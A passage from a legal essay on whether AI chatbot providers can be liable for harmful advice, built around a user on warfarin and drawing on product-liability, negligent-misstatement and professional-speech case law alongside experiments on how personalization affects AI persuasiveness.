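American courts have made an exception for aeronautical charts, though these are also printed information. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (9th Cir. 1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, killing everyone on board. Every figure on the pilots' chart was correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, appeared to share a scale when one covered five times the distance of the other. The court held that this made the chart a defective product.

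*Brocklesby v. United States* (9th Cir. 1985) went further, upholding strict liability against the chart's maker, Jeppesen, even though the chart accurately depicted a landing procedure that the government had designed badly. Jeppesen, like Putnam, had passed on somebody else's mistake, but it had also turned the government's text into a graphic tool for pilots to fly by.

The mushroom hunters argued that the encyclopedia was like a chart, since both depict nature and people use both in dangerous activities. The Ninth Circuit called this their stronger argument but rejected it. The court compared a chart to a compass, which can injure its user by malfunctioning, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be like a compass.

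The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the mushroom hunters used the book's descriptions to decide what was safe to eat, much as a pilot uses a chart to decide when it is safe to descend. One possible justification is that a pilot in cloud has to act on the chart at once, while someone with a basket of mushrooms has time to consult another source. The court did not give this reason, but it would fit premise 3, about the reader's own judgment.

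In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian shopper bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval, slipped on a vinyl floor and was injured. She alleged that the soles were dangerously slippery and that the magazine had not tested them properly. The appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's owner for negligent misrepresentation, but not for strict product liability. The owner had claimed to have examined the goods and had used the seal to persuade people to buy them. The court in *Winter* distinguished the case because Putnam had neither examined the book independently nor guaranteed it. A publisher can therefore owe a duty to thousands of strangers if it invites them to rely on its checking.

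The last exception depends on intent. In 1993 a contract killer used instructions from a manual published by Paladin Enterprises to murder three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued the publisher. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded that it had meant the book to attract and assist criminals and that it had assisted this one. But in *Rice v. Paladin* (4th Cir. 1997), the appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that intentionally helps people commit murder, and it sent the case back for trial. Paladin settled in 1999.

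The judges in *Rice* warned that foreseeing misuse, or even knowing that it could happen, might not be enough to make a publisher liable. Few publishers will make Paladin's concession, so the exception is narrow. Still, the case shows that a text can lose its protection even if it is fixed, printed and sold to everyone.

### Reasons that depend on a fixed text for everyone

Some of the reasoning in these cases would apply to words in any form. Ideas are intangible whether they come from a book, a chat or a doctor, and the fear that strict liability would silence people applies to all three. But a doctor can be liable for negligence. These reasons therefore support treating an AI answer like a book only on strict liability, and they don't settle whether the AI provider can be liable for negligence.

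The chart cases complicate even that conclusion. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (2d Cir. 1983), the court treated charts as products partly because Jeppesen mass-produced them, and it contrasted them with technical data tailored to an individual buyer. Selling the same chart to every buyer therefore made strict liability more likely. An AI company could argue that a reply written for one man isn't mass-produced. The man could answer that the model behind the reply is, and that a model that fails to account for his medication is malfunctioning, like a bad compass. *Krone* raises the same difficulty, because a newspaper carries advice that somebody else has written, while a chatbot generates the advice itself when it runs.

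The worry about fragile audiences in *McCollum* depends much more on everyone getting the same text. If Osbourne had to make his songs safe for the most vulnerable listener, every other listener would get the tamer version. A chatbot can warn the man on warfarin about bleeding and leave the answer unchanged for everyone else. Liability could still restrict speech, because a nervous company might give everyone cautious answers, but other readers would no longer automatically lose out.

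The court's refusal to make publishers check their books is harder to classify. A fixed text is easier to check than an AI's replies, because one expert could have read the mushroom book once and protected all its readers, yet the court refused to require even that. Developers cannot review every reply, as Tone points out, so AI companies have a stronger case than Putnam had. But the court was describing a publisher that distributes other people's work. A company that designs a system to answer questions has a different role, and testing how the system behaves is an ordinary part of designing it.

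The argument about warnings also changes. Putnam could not have known what to warn about without studying the whole book, but the man with the sore knee reveals in his own message which warning he needs. The provider would still have to test whether its system gives such warnings reliably, and a court that followed *Winter* closely might decline to require that testing.

*Watters* and *Daniel* rest on the defendant's distance from the individual, which is premise 4. A game company cannot examine its customers, and a news service does not know what its subscribers plan to do with a report. A chatbot's user, however, may have told it the relevant facts. But knowledge alone may not be enough for a duty. The Sixth Circuit mentioned an exception for someone who fails to prevent the suicide of a person known to be suicidal, but its example was a jailer or other custodian, who knows about the risk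 and also has the person in their care. The man with the sore knee could show that the system had received the relevant fact, but he would probably also have to show that the provider had taken on some responsibility for using it.

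## How the law treats advice given to a particular person

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 distinguishes people who publish investment advice from people who advise individual clients. It requires advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which can expel advisers convicted of certain crimes. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a disgraced adviser who had turned to writing newsletters.

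### The newsletter and the hotline

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because he had been convicted of crimes that included taking a client's money and stealing from a bank. He kept publishing newsletters. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, recommended buying, selling or holding particular stocks, and advertised a telephone hotline. The SEC sued to stop him, though it did not argue that anything in the newsletters was false.

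The trial judge let Lowe keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Lowe defended only the newsletters and did not contest the ban on a hotline for personal advice. He won, so he could recommend a stock to 19,000 readers but still could not advise a caller on whether to buy it.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five of the eight justices who took part. He held that the Act covers people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and that a newsletter does not become personal by naming specific stocks. Lowe was presumptively outside the Act as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into the relationship of trust that an adviser has with a client. Stevens noted that the SEC had not shown that Lowe controlled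 subscribers' money, made decisions for them or discussed their investments with them individually.

Stevens thought that personal dealings carry dangers of fraud and overreaching that publications sold on the open market do not. Justice Byron White was less sure, and gave the example of scalping, in which an adviser secretly buys a stock, recommends it, and sells when his followers push up the price. Scalping works best with a large readership. Published advice therefore has its own dangers, and the case for treating personal advice differently can't be that it is always riskier.

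White and two other justices agreed that Lowe should win, but for a different reason. They thought he was an adviser under the Act, but that the First Amendment prevented the government from stopping his newsletters. *Once in Doubt* (2000), a case note in the Yale Law Journal, quotes the test White proposed. Under this test, a person is practising a profession, which the government may license, if he "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and purports to exercise judgment in light of that client's needs and circumstances. Without that personal connection, a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speech. *Once in Doubt* infers that White required both tailored advice and a person-to-person relationship.

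The exchange between the chatbot and the man with the sore knee is not "entirely impersonal", since he described his own situation and received an answer that went to nobody else. It is less clear whether the exchange meets White's test. The word "purports" in that test supports the man's case, because an adviser who ignores what a client has told him may still appear to be exercising judgment for that client. The provider could reply that the chatbot answered one question and never took charge of the man's treatment.

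### Stock tips in a chat room

In the late 1990s Gun Soo Oh Park, known online as Tokyo Joe, emailed stock picks to 3,800 paying subscribers and answered questions in a members' chat room. He took in more than $1 million in about a year. The SEC accused him of fraud under the Advisers Act, including scalping. Park argued that the Act did not apply to him because he gave no personalized advice. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case, noting that he had emailed individual accounts and answered individual questions, and that he might have tailored his advice to the kind of person who subscribes to a stock-picking site.

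*Once in Doubt* criticises this reasoning. An email list usually sends everyone the same message, and nobody alleged that Park sent different picks to widowed pensioners than to people who gamble on technology stocks. Every publication caters to some audience, so on the court's logic even the New York Times would be giving personalized advice. The note compares a publisher who occasionally answers subscribers to an editor replying to letters, and distinguishes both from someone whose main business is online consultation. It warns that courts that stretch the word "personalized" to catch a fraudster may weaken the free speech protection of honest publishers.

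Courts could make the same mistake with chatbots by counting every typed reply as personal advice. A chatbot would then be an adviser even if it only explained what warfarin is. But AI companies can gain little from the note's comparison with an editor, because chatbots mostly answer individual questions.

### Careless answers and known reliance

*Lowe* and *Park* concern who must follow the rules for investment advisers. The law of negligent misstatement, which covers careless statements that other people act on, determines whether someone harmed by bad advice can recover damages. The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1963. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was placing advertisements for a company called Easipower and would have to pay for them itself if Easipower didn't. Through its own bank, it asked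 Easipower's bank, Heller, whether the company was financially sound. Heller gave a favourable reference, free of charge and "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and Hedley Byrne lost about £17,000.

The judges held that a careless statement can make the speaker liable even without a contract, but that Heller's disclaimer protected it from liability. Lord Reid explained why the speaker's knowledge matters. A person who realises that someone is trusting his skill and judgment can stay silent, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer, in which case he accepts some responsibility for taking care. Lord Reid did not apply this to opinions given on social occasions, even when the speaker can see that a listener may be influenced.

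Heller knew little about Hedley Byrne, but it could tell that the inquiry concerned an advertising contract and that whoever was behind it would use the answer to decide whether to extend credit. This weakens premise 4 of the parity argument, that the provider knows as little about the individual as a publisher does. A duty can arise from knowing what an answer is for, even if the adviser cannot identify the person, and a man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen has made the purpose of his question plain.

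American law has separate rules for financial loss and physical injury. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the summary of American law that the court consulted in *Winter*, covers financial loss. It makes a business liable for carelessly supplying false information that people justifiably rely on. But the person who lost money must belong to a limited group that the business meant to guide, or knew its customer meant to guide, and must have relied on the information in the kind of transaction the business had in mind.

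Two New York decisions by Judge Benjamin Cardozo show how much this limit matters. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight of a shipment. The weighers sent a copy of the certificate to the buyer, knowing that the buyer would rely on it to calculate the payment. They had overstated the weight, and the buyer recovered the overpayment from them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified a company's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would show them to banks and other creditors, but not which ones. A lender who relied on one could not sue for negligence, because Cardozo feared that a single careless slip could otherwise expose accountants to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of.

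Section 311 covers physical injury and is broader. Anyone who carelessly gives another person false information can be liable if that person reasonably relies on it and is hurt. According to the official commentary, the rule applies especially to people who professionally give information on which safety depends, such as doctors. It also applies to anyone who undertakes to give information while pursuing their own interests and should realise that someone's safety may depend on it. The cases Bambauer mentions, in which one person wrongly told another that no car was coming, fit this rule.

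The difference between the two sections makes *Daniel v. Dow Jones* less useful to AI companies. Daniel lost money, and the court had reason to fear claims from thousands of other investors. The man with the sore knee would be suing over a bleed, and only he would have received the reply. Section 311 still has limits. The mushroom hunters in *Winter* were also physically injured, and the court found that their publisher owed them no duty.

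The man would also have to show that the chatbot gave him false information, but "Most adults can use ibuprofen" is true. His best argument is that the meaning of a sentence depends on the question it answers. He asked whether he could take the drug, so he would naturally understand the reply as a yes. Section 311 supports this argument because it covers carelessness in communicating information as well as in checking it. A reader who finds the same sentence in a book has less reason to take it as a statement about himself, because it isn't a reply to his question.

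AI companies usually warn users that answers may be wrong, so they could try to rely on a disclaimer as Heller did. Such warnings would probably help most when the loss is financial. In Britain, a business can no longer use a notice to avoid liability to consumers for personal injury caused by its negligence, although a warning may still affect whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer. A general warning at the bottom of the screen also does little to correct the impression that the reply took account of the blood thinner.

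### Haupt's account of professional advice

Like the bankers in *Hedley Byrne* and the weighers in *Glanzer*, doctors and lawyers have special skills, but they owe their clients much more than a careful answer. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, law professor Claudia Haupt (2019) traces their duties to the fact that professionals know things their clients need for important decisions but cannot work out or check themselves. In public debate, American law generally leaves listeners to decide which opinions are sound. A patient can't do that with a diagnosis, so the law tries to make sure the advice is good before the patient relies on it.

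States do this partly by licensing professionals and disciplining those who break the rules. Professionals also owe fiduciary duties, so they must act with care and in the client's interests. If their advice falls below the standard of their profession and causes harm, the client can sue for malpractice, and Haupt writes that the First Amendment is no defence. She measures good advice by the range of views the profession's "knowledge community" accepts. Two doctors may therefore disagree without either committing malpractice, but a doctor who prescribes something no competent colleague would accept may be liable.

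This account challenges premise 3 and Tone's view that readers can weigh an idea and reject it. In Haupt's view, patients can make an informed and independent choice only if the information they receive is accurate and complete. Malpractice law therefore supports the patient's judgment instead of replacing it.

The gap in knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the mushroom hunters couldn't check the encyclopedia either, and they lost in court. Haupt adds another part when she says that people want experts to give them a personal response drawn from general knowledge. A reader of a medical textbook knows he has to apply it to his own case, whereas a patient pays the doctor to do that and often can't tell whether the doctor did it well.

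Haupt would start with these existing rules when AI gives professional advice. A doctor who uses and supervises an AI system remains responsible. She thinks a system that gives professional advice without supervision should need advance approval, much as a doctor needs a licence. She also quotes the law professor Frank Pasquale, who argues that the maker of a diagnostic device should have to meet the same standards as the physician the device replaces.

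Haupt acknowledges that some of the old rules fit AI badly. The threat of losing a licence can make a doctor more careful, but not a machine learning system, so discipline would have to fall on the people who build or use it. The standard of care is also uncertain, because malpractice law compares a doctor with other doctors, and an AI system may become better at diagnosis than they are. Haupt suggests that product liability could apply instead as systems become more autonomous. A design is defective under one version of that law if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under another if the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer alternative. The man with the sore knee could use either test, since most users would expect a chatbot to remember a medicine they mentioned three messages earlier, and the company may have been able to train it to do so.

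Her approach works best when the advice is clearly professional. In *Artificial Professional Advice*, a companion article on medicine, Haupt says that new rules become necessary when AI changes the relationship between patient and health-care provider in ways that threaten the values behind it. A general chatbot raises a more basic difficulty, because the chatbot's provider can deny that any such relationship exists, even though a user may trust the chatbot as if one did. In *Misplaced Trust in Artificial Professional Advice*, Haupt (2026) again treats the gap between what a professional and a client know as the basis of their relationship. If users trust a chatbot to close that gap but its provider owes them none of a professional's duties, they lack the protection that makes it reasonable to trust a doctor.

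### Free speech for people who advise for a living

The Supreme Court has moved away from the idea that professional advice deserves less free speech protection. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy clinics, which discourage abortion, to post notices that included information about state-funded abortions. Several lower courts had recognised "professional speech" as a separate category that governments could regulate more freely. The Court rejected that category and ruled against California.

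It still lets courts apply a less strict test when a law makes businesses disclose plain facts about their services, or when a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Informed consent rules are an example of the second kind, because they govern what a surgeon must say before an operation. Neither exception depends on whether the speaker has a professional licence.

*Hines v. Pardue* shows how much *NIFLA* changed. Ronald Hines, a retired and disabled veterinarian in Texas, wrote online articles about pet health. Pet owners began writing to him, and he answered questions about their animals by email and telephone but did not prescribe drugs. Texas did not object to the articles. But its rules required a vet to examine an animal, or visit the premises where it was kept, before giving advice about it, and in 2013 the state disciplined him. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals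 court that covers Texas, rejected his free speech claim in 2015 because it saw the rule as a regulation of his profession. Hines sued again after *NIFLA*, and in 2024 the same court ruled that Texas was regulating his speech. It held that the rule failed even intermediate scrutiny because the state had not shown that his advice caused real harm.

Hines's emails resemble a chatbot's advice more than anything in *Winter* does. He typed advice to one person at a time, based on what that person had told him, without seeing the patient. The decision is good evidence that tailoring advice does not remove First Amendment protection. But the case concerned Texas's ban on giving advice this way, whether or not the advice was good, and not a pet owner's lawsuit over an animal's death.

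The Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law prohibits licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allows them to support a client's "identity exploration" or gender transition. Counsellors who break the law can be fined or lose their licences. Lower courts had upheld the law as a rule about professional conduct that needed only a rational basis.

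The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one and sent the case back for a more demanding review. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that calling speech a treatment does not turn it into conduct. As applied to Chiles, the law let her express one view to clients and forbade the opposite one, which the Constitution almost never permits. Colorado had conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. Gorsuch also warned against writing the current professional consensus into law. When psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state to stop counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

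The ruling is a problem for Haupt, who wrote in 2019 that the usual ban on regulating speech by its content is incompatible with professional speech. It also helps the parity argument. Chiles had a licence, a personal relationship with each client and a method she adapted to each client's goals, and the Court still gave her words strong protection. If those features did not lower the protection, it is hard to see why tailoring alone should lower it for a chatbot.

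Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, and Gorsuch's answer matters more for an injured user. He wrote that a patient suing for malpractice must prove that the professional breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury. Citing an earlier case about fraudulent fundraising, he said that demanding proof requirements may leave enough "breathing room" for protected speech. Under Colorado's law, however, the state could punish Chiles for expressing a view even if nobody had been hurt. He added that malpractice law sometimes lets a patient agree to unusual treatment, but Colorado's law did not.

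Gorsuch gave no sign of wanting to end malpractice suits over words, though he did not hold that all of them are constitutional. *Chiles v. Salazar*, an analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, concludes that malpractice suits appear to survive, as does discipline for harm to a particular patient. It explains that free speech law tends to tolerate suits by people seeking compensation for their own injuries more readily than general rules that the government enforces. A patient has to prove only that the therapist should have known the treatment was wrong for this patient, not that it is bad for everyone. The man with the sore knee would be making the same kind of claim, because he accepts that most adults can use ibuprofen and complains that he was an exception.

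The blog also points out that malpractice insurers could refuse to cover conversion therapy or charge more for it, which might discourage it almost as much as a ban would. This supports premise 5, about the harm to useful speech. An AI company that kept losing individual suits might stop answering questions about drugs, even if no legislature could order it to.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that regulate speech on a subject without taking sides. She thought such laws would raise a harder question when applied to speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices, and might not need the strictest review because they may pose little risk that the government is suppressing ideas. A rule requiring chatbots to ask about other medicines before answering a question about a drug could be of this kind, since it would apply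 only to certain content but would not favour any opinion.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, doubted that states can regulate health care without taking sides, because setting any standard of care means preferring some treatments to others. She wrote that nobody would object if a state required doctors to discourage smoking. She quoted White's opinion in *Lowe* to argue that governments can still regulate a profession when its practice involves speech. She also drew on Haupt and other scholars to describe a narrow category of professional medical speech, which covers what a health professional says to a patient, within the professional's expertise, to provide care. She thought that patients in that setting need competence more than debate, and that states should be able to enforce professional standards whether treatment consists of words or surgery. She feared that the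 ruling might eventually shield treatment by speech from malpractice law as well. Gorsuch's remarks on malpractice make that unlikely for now, but lower courts have not yet settled how broadly to apply them.

### What a chatbot would need to count as an adviser

Whether the adviser has a licence is the least important of the possible dividing lines. Lord Reid's reasoning in *Hedley Byrne* did not depend on one, and section 311 is not confined to professionals. Chiles and Hines kept their freedom of speech even though both were licensed. A licence mainly helps a court decide which standard of care to apply and gives the state something to revoke. A chatbot has no licence for a medical board to suspend, but that would not defeat a negligence claim.

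Tailoring mattered a great deal in *Lowe*, but a duty of care can exist without it. The weighers in *Glanzer* owed the buyer a duty even though the weight of the beans did not depend on who was buying them. Tailoring is also not always enough to create a duty, because someone who uses an online dose calculator does not obviously become a patient. In negligence, tailoring matters mainly as evidence about reliance. People have more reason to rely on an answer that seems to fit their own case, and an adviser who has heard the details has more reason to expect them to.

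Known reliance explains more of the results. The weighers and Heller knew that someone would use their answer for a particular decision, while the accountants in *Ultramares* and the news service in *Daniel* knew only that their information would circulate. But Lord Reid's guest at a social occasion may also know that a listener will act on what he says, yet he owes no duty. The adviser must also have agreed to answer in circumstances where people expect care. This is a kind of relationship, though a much more limited one than that between doctor and patient.

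A chatbot can tailor its replies, and users often reveal how they plan to rely on them. Under section 311, it may be enough that the company should have realised that people who ask whether they can take a drug often then take it, even if none of its employees saw the message. Whether the company has accepted the task of advising depends on what it offers. A company that invites users to connect their medication lists and ask about their health has gone further towards accepting that task than one that adds a general chatbot to a search page.

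The man's claim is therefore strongest if he connected the chatbot to a record that lists warfarin, and still reasonable if he mentioned his blood thinner three messages earlier. If he never mentioned it and the chatbot had no record of it, he would have to argue that the chatbot should have asked. Doctors have a duty to ask, but nobody suggested that Heller had to find out more about Hedley Byrne before it answered.

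## Tailoring advice and arguments to the person

In *Lowe*, the Supreme Court treated personalized advice differently from newsletters. Both sides of the dispute over chatbots could cite the many experiments that researchers have since run on personalized messages. But personalization can mean at least three things, and most of the experiments study the two that matter least in court.

Suppose the man with the sore knee writes in a breezy style and has told the chatbot that he takes warfarin and loves gardening. The chatbot could fit its advice to the facts by telling him to avoid ibuprofen until he has spoken to a pharmacist. It could choose an argument that suits him by telling him that ibuprofen will soon have him gardening again. Or it could match his tone. Only the warfarin changes what he ought to do, since mentioning gardening or matching his tone could make either good or bad advice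 more appealing.

Health researchers draw similar distinctions. A 2008 classification, described in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), separates content matching, which addresses what influences a particular person's behaviour, from contextualization, which puts a message in a setting familiar to that person. The classification also includes simply telling people that a message is customized for them. A chatbot can give that impression without saying so, because its reply appears below the user's question.

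### What the experiments can show about liability

The law is mostly concerned with whether advice fits the facts. Both White's test in *Lowe* and malpractice law depend on the circumstances of the individual client or patient. An adviser's choice of analogies or vocabulary is largely irrelevant to both, though it may matter if a client complains of fraud or pressure.

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers choose a position in advance and have a system argue for it. They vary the arguments or the tone and measure how much people's opinions change. This is a good way to test premise 2, about the effect on the reader. But the advice doesn't depend on each person's circumstances, so the results don't show how readily people follow advice that does.

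The experiments also measure averages, while the man's lawsuit would be about a single reply. That reply could have misled him even if personalization had no effect on the average person. A large average effect, in turn, would not establish that the company owed him a duty. The experiments are more useful to a legislature deciding whether personalized AI needs special rules than to a court deciding his case.

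### Health leaflets and political messages

Researchers studied tailored health advice long before chatbots could write it. *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) combined 57 studies of tailored printed materials, with 58,454 participants. Tailoring had a small positive effect on health behaviour, a correlation of 0.074. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, that correlation would mean that roughly 54% of those who received tailored materials did so, compared with 46% of the others.

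These leaflets were closer to personal advice than the materials in most later experiments. According to *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, an article on a programme for people with a rare sensitivity to sunlight, the studies used materials tailored to readers' existing behaviour, psychological factors, or a mixture of these and demographics. A leaflet could therefore address what a reader was doing, not just mention their age.

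The size of the effect depended partly on what the researchers compared the tailored materials with. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* found that tailored messages about exercise significantly outperformed no message, or a message about something else, in all six studies that made that comparison. They significantly outperformed a general message about exercise in only one study out of six. The second comparison is the relevant one for premise 2, because the alternative to a chatbot's answer is a book rather than no advice.

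Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored political messages with general ones. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote thousands of short messages on four American policy issues. Some participants read a message tailored to attributes such as their age, gender and party, while others read a general message or one tailored to the wrong attributes. The general messages raised support for the position by an average of 6.2 percentage points over a control group, and the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, but on sanctions against China the general message was clearly more persuasive, at 11.9 points against 7.3. Giving GPT-4 more information about the reader made no clear difference.

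Perhaps the best arguments on these issues work for almost everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what different groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes that put readers off. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of 77,000 people that also found personalization ineffective. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

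The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that age and party are too crude, and that tailoring needs richer information such as personality. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that these attributes strongly shape political attitudes and are the information campaigns have. But they agreed that their result does not rule out an advantage from other methods. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that participants rated ads matched to their personality as more persuasive, but people can call an ad persuasive without changing their minds.

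### A correction to the debate experiment

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes. Each person argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

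People had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without it. Because the opponent and the access to data both differ, this comparison can't isolate the effect of personal data. The article originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it.

Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026, in *Author Correction* (2026), after finding a calculation error. The estimated advantage of personal data is now 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% disadvantage to a 128% advantage. Personal data may well have helped GPT-4 a great deal, but the experiment was too small to establish that it helped at all. The 2025 article therefore does not prove that personalization makes AI more persuasive.

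### When personal details help and when they distract

Two 2026 experiments tested personalization in advice rather than political debate, and got nearly opposite results. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, kept the underlying arguments or evidence the same for everyone, and varied personal references and tone separately.

Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain about a flood barrier for an invented city, so that nobody would already have an opinion. Participants read an expert assessment recommending that the city set money aside for the project's risks, and decided whether to approve it. They then questioned an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Every version of the assistant used the same prepared points. One version explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, another added praise and emojis, and a third did both.

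The plain assistant was the most persuasive, though the one that added both personal analogies and warmth was about as persuasive. The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts by about seven points more, on a 100-point scale, than the assistant that added only analogies or the one that added only warmth. Personalization made no detectable difference to the final decision. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Because nobody decided twice without talking to an assistant, the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway.

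The personal analogies added about 21 words to the answers but no information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the answers' length and readability, the separate penalties for analogies and warmth were no longer statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that personal analogies did not help than that they did harm.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that personal references could have a large effect. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers chose real companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and hid the companies' names. An AI then argued for one of the six possible rankings. The researchers had assigned this ranking in advance, without regard to the participant's circumstances,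 but the AI presented it as its own judgment.

For half the participants, the AI connected every reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, income, age or household. It might tell someone who valued security that they would rather own something that lasts. Of the participants who received these tailored replies, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. They also moved closer to the AI's ranking on average. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality seemed to have a smaller effect, 53% against 41%, which was no longer significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

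Of these experiments, this one is the most like the ibuprofen case. The AI talked as if its recommendation suited the participant, but nobody had chosen it for that person. People responded differently with the personal references than without them, even though the companies, evidence and recommendations were the same, which is hard to reconcile with premise 2.

The result has limits, though. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by almost exactly the same amount with and without personal references. No one had money at stake. The AI also received several facts about each person at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

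Participants noticed the personalization and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the AI as more accurate or trustworthy. Noticing the influence did not stop them from acting on it, which bears on premise 3, about the reader's own judgment. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found something similar when they added warnings to political ads matched to personality (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). But changing one's mind is not always a failure of judgment. All three stocks were reasonable choices, so Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether people's decisions got worse.

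### Effects over several days

A single conversation may not show the effects of a chatbot accumulating information about someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had information from earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a control group's had only the current conversation.

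Most of the changes came from repeated use. As the days went by, people in all three groups felt closer to the AI and found it more competent and useful. The groups did not differ significantly. In a separate task at the end, people who had used a personalized AI were no more likely than the control group to accept impossible suggestions.

Personalization initially reduced people's reported uptake of advice. After the first day, uptake was roughly 0.4 standard deviations lower in both personalized groups than in the control group. It then rose in every group, and the questionnaire group partly caught up. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. That can't fully explain the result for the memory group, because their AI had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same personalization instructions as the questionnaire group's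 AI, and these may have changed its advice in some other way.

People whose AI had a memory also came to reveal personal information at a faster rate than the control group, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. This matters for premise 4, about what the provider knows, because an AI with a memory may lead people to tell it more.

### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is that some personal details are more relevant to the decision than others. Someone's age and income affect how they should invest, but their hobby doesn't affect the budget for a flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision increased agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. If relevance is the reason, tailoring advice about painkillers to a man's medication should affect his response more than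 tailoring it to his love of gardening. None of these experiments tested that directly.

The measured effect of tailoring also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. It can easily beat no message, but it has less room to improve on a general message that is already persuasive. GPT-4's general messages were persuasive on three of the four issues Hackenburg and Margetts studied, and the plain assistant in the flood experiment had already reduced many people's confidence in the experts.

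People's prior views may explain some of the remaining differences. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 with personal data had a clear advantage over human opponents on topics where opinions tend to be weak or moderate, but not on the most divisive ones. This suggests that personalization works best on people without firm views. The flood experiment doesn't fit that pattern, because nobody had a prior view and the personal analogies still didn't help. People who know nothing about a subject may just want a clear explanation, while investors who have already given reasons for their choice may be more interested in how the evidence applies to them.

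Tailoring can also backfire when it is wrong. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the wrong attributes were only half as persuasive as general ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, in which people read appeals for donations and could then give part of a ten-cent bonus to charities. One experiment found that appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person were less effective, and the other found that accurately personalized appeals were more effective.

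Readers can often tell when an appeal is meant for somebody else. The man with the sore knee can't tell that from "Most adults can use ibuprofen," which sounds as suitable for him as for anyone. He might trust the chatbot less if it misjudged his tastes, but he may not notice a mistake about his medication until he starts bleeding.

### When general advice is more dangerous

Most of these experiments use personalization to influence people. It could also protect the man on warfarin from advice that is safe for most adults but riskier for him. A chatbot that uses what he has said can put the bleeding warning in its first sentence, where he is less likely to miss it than in a book's list of exceptions.

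A law that discouraged every kind of personalization would therefore make some advice more dangerous. Treating the three kinds differently would make more sense. A company might have to test whether its chatbot takes account of medicines that users mention, while a separate rule could limit the use of personal details to push a product. Neither rule would need to cover tone.

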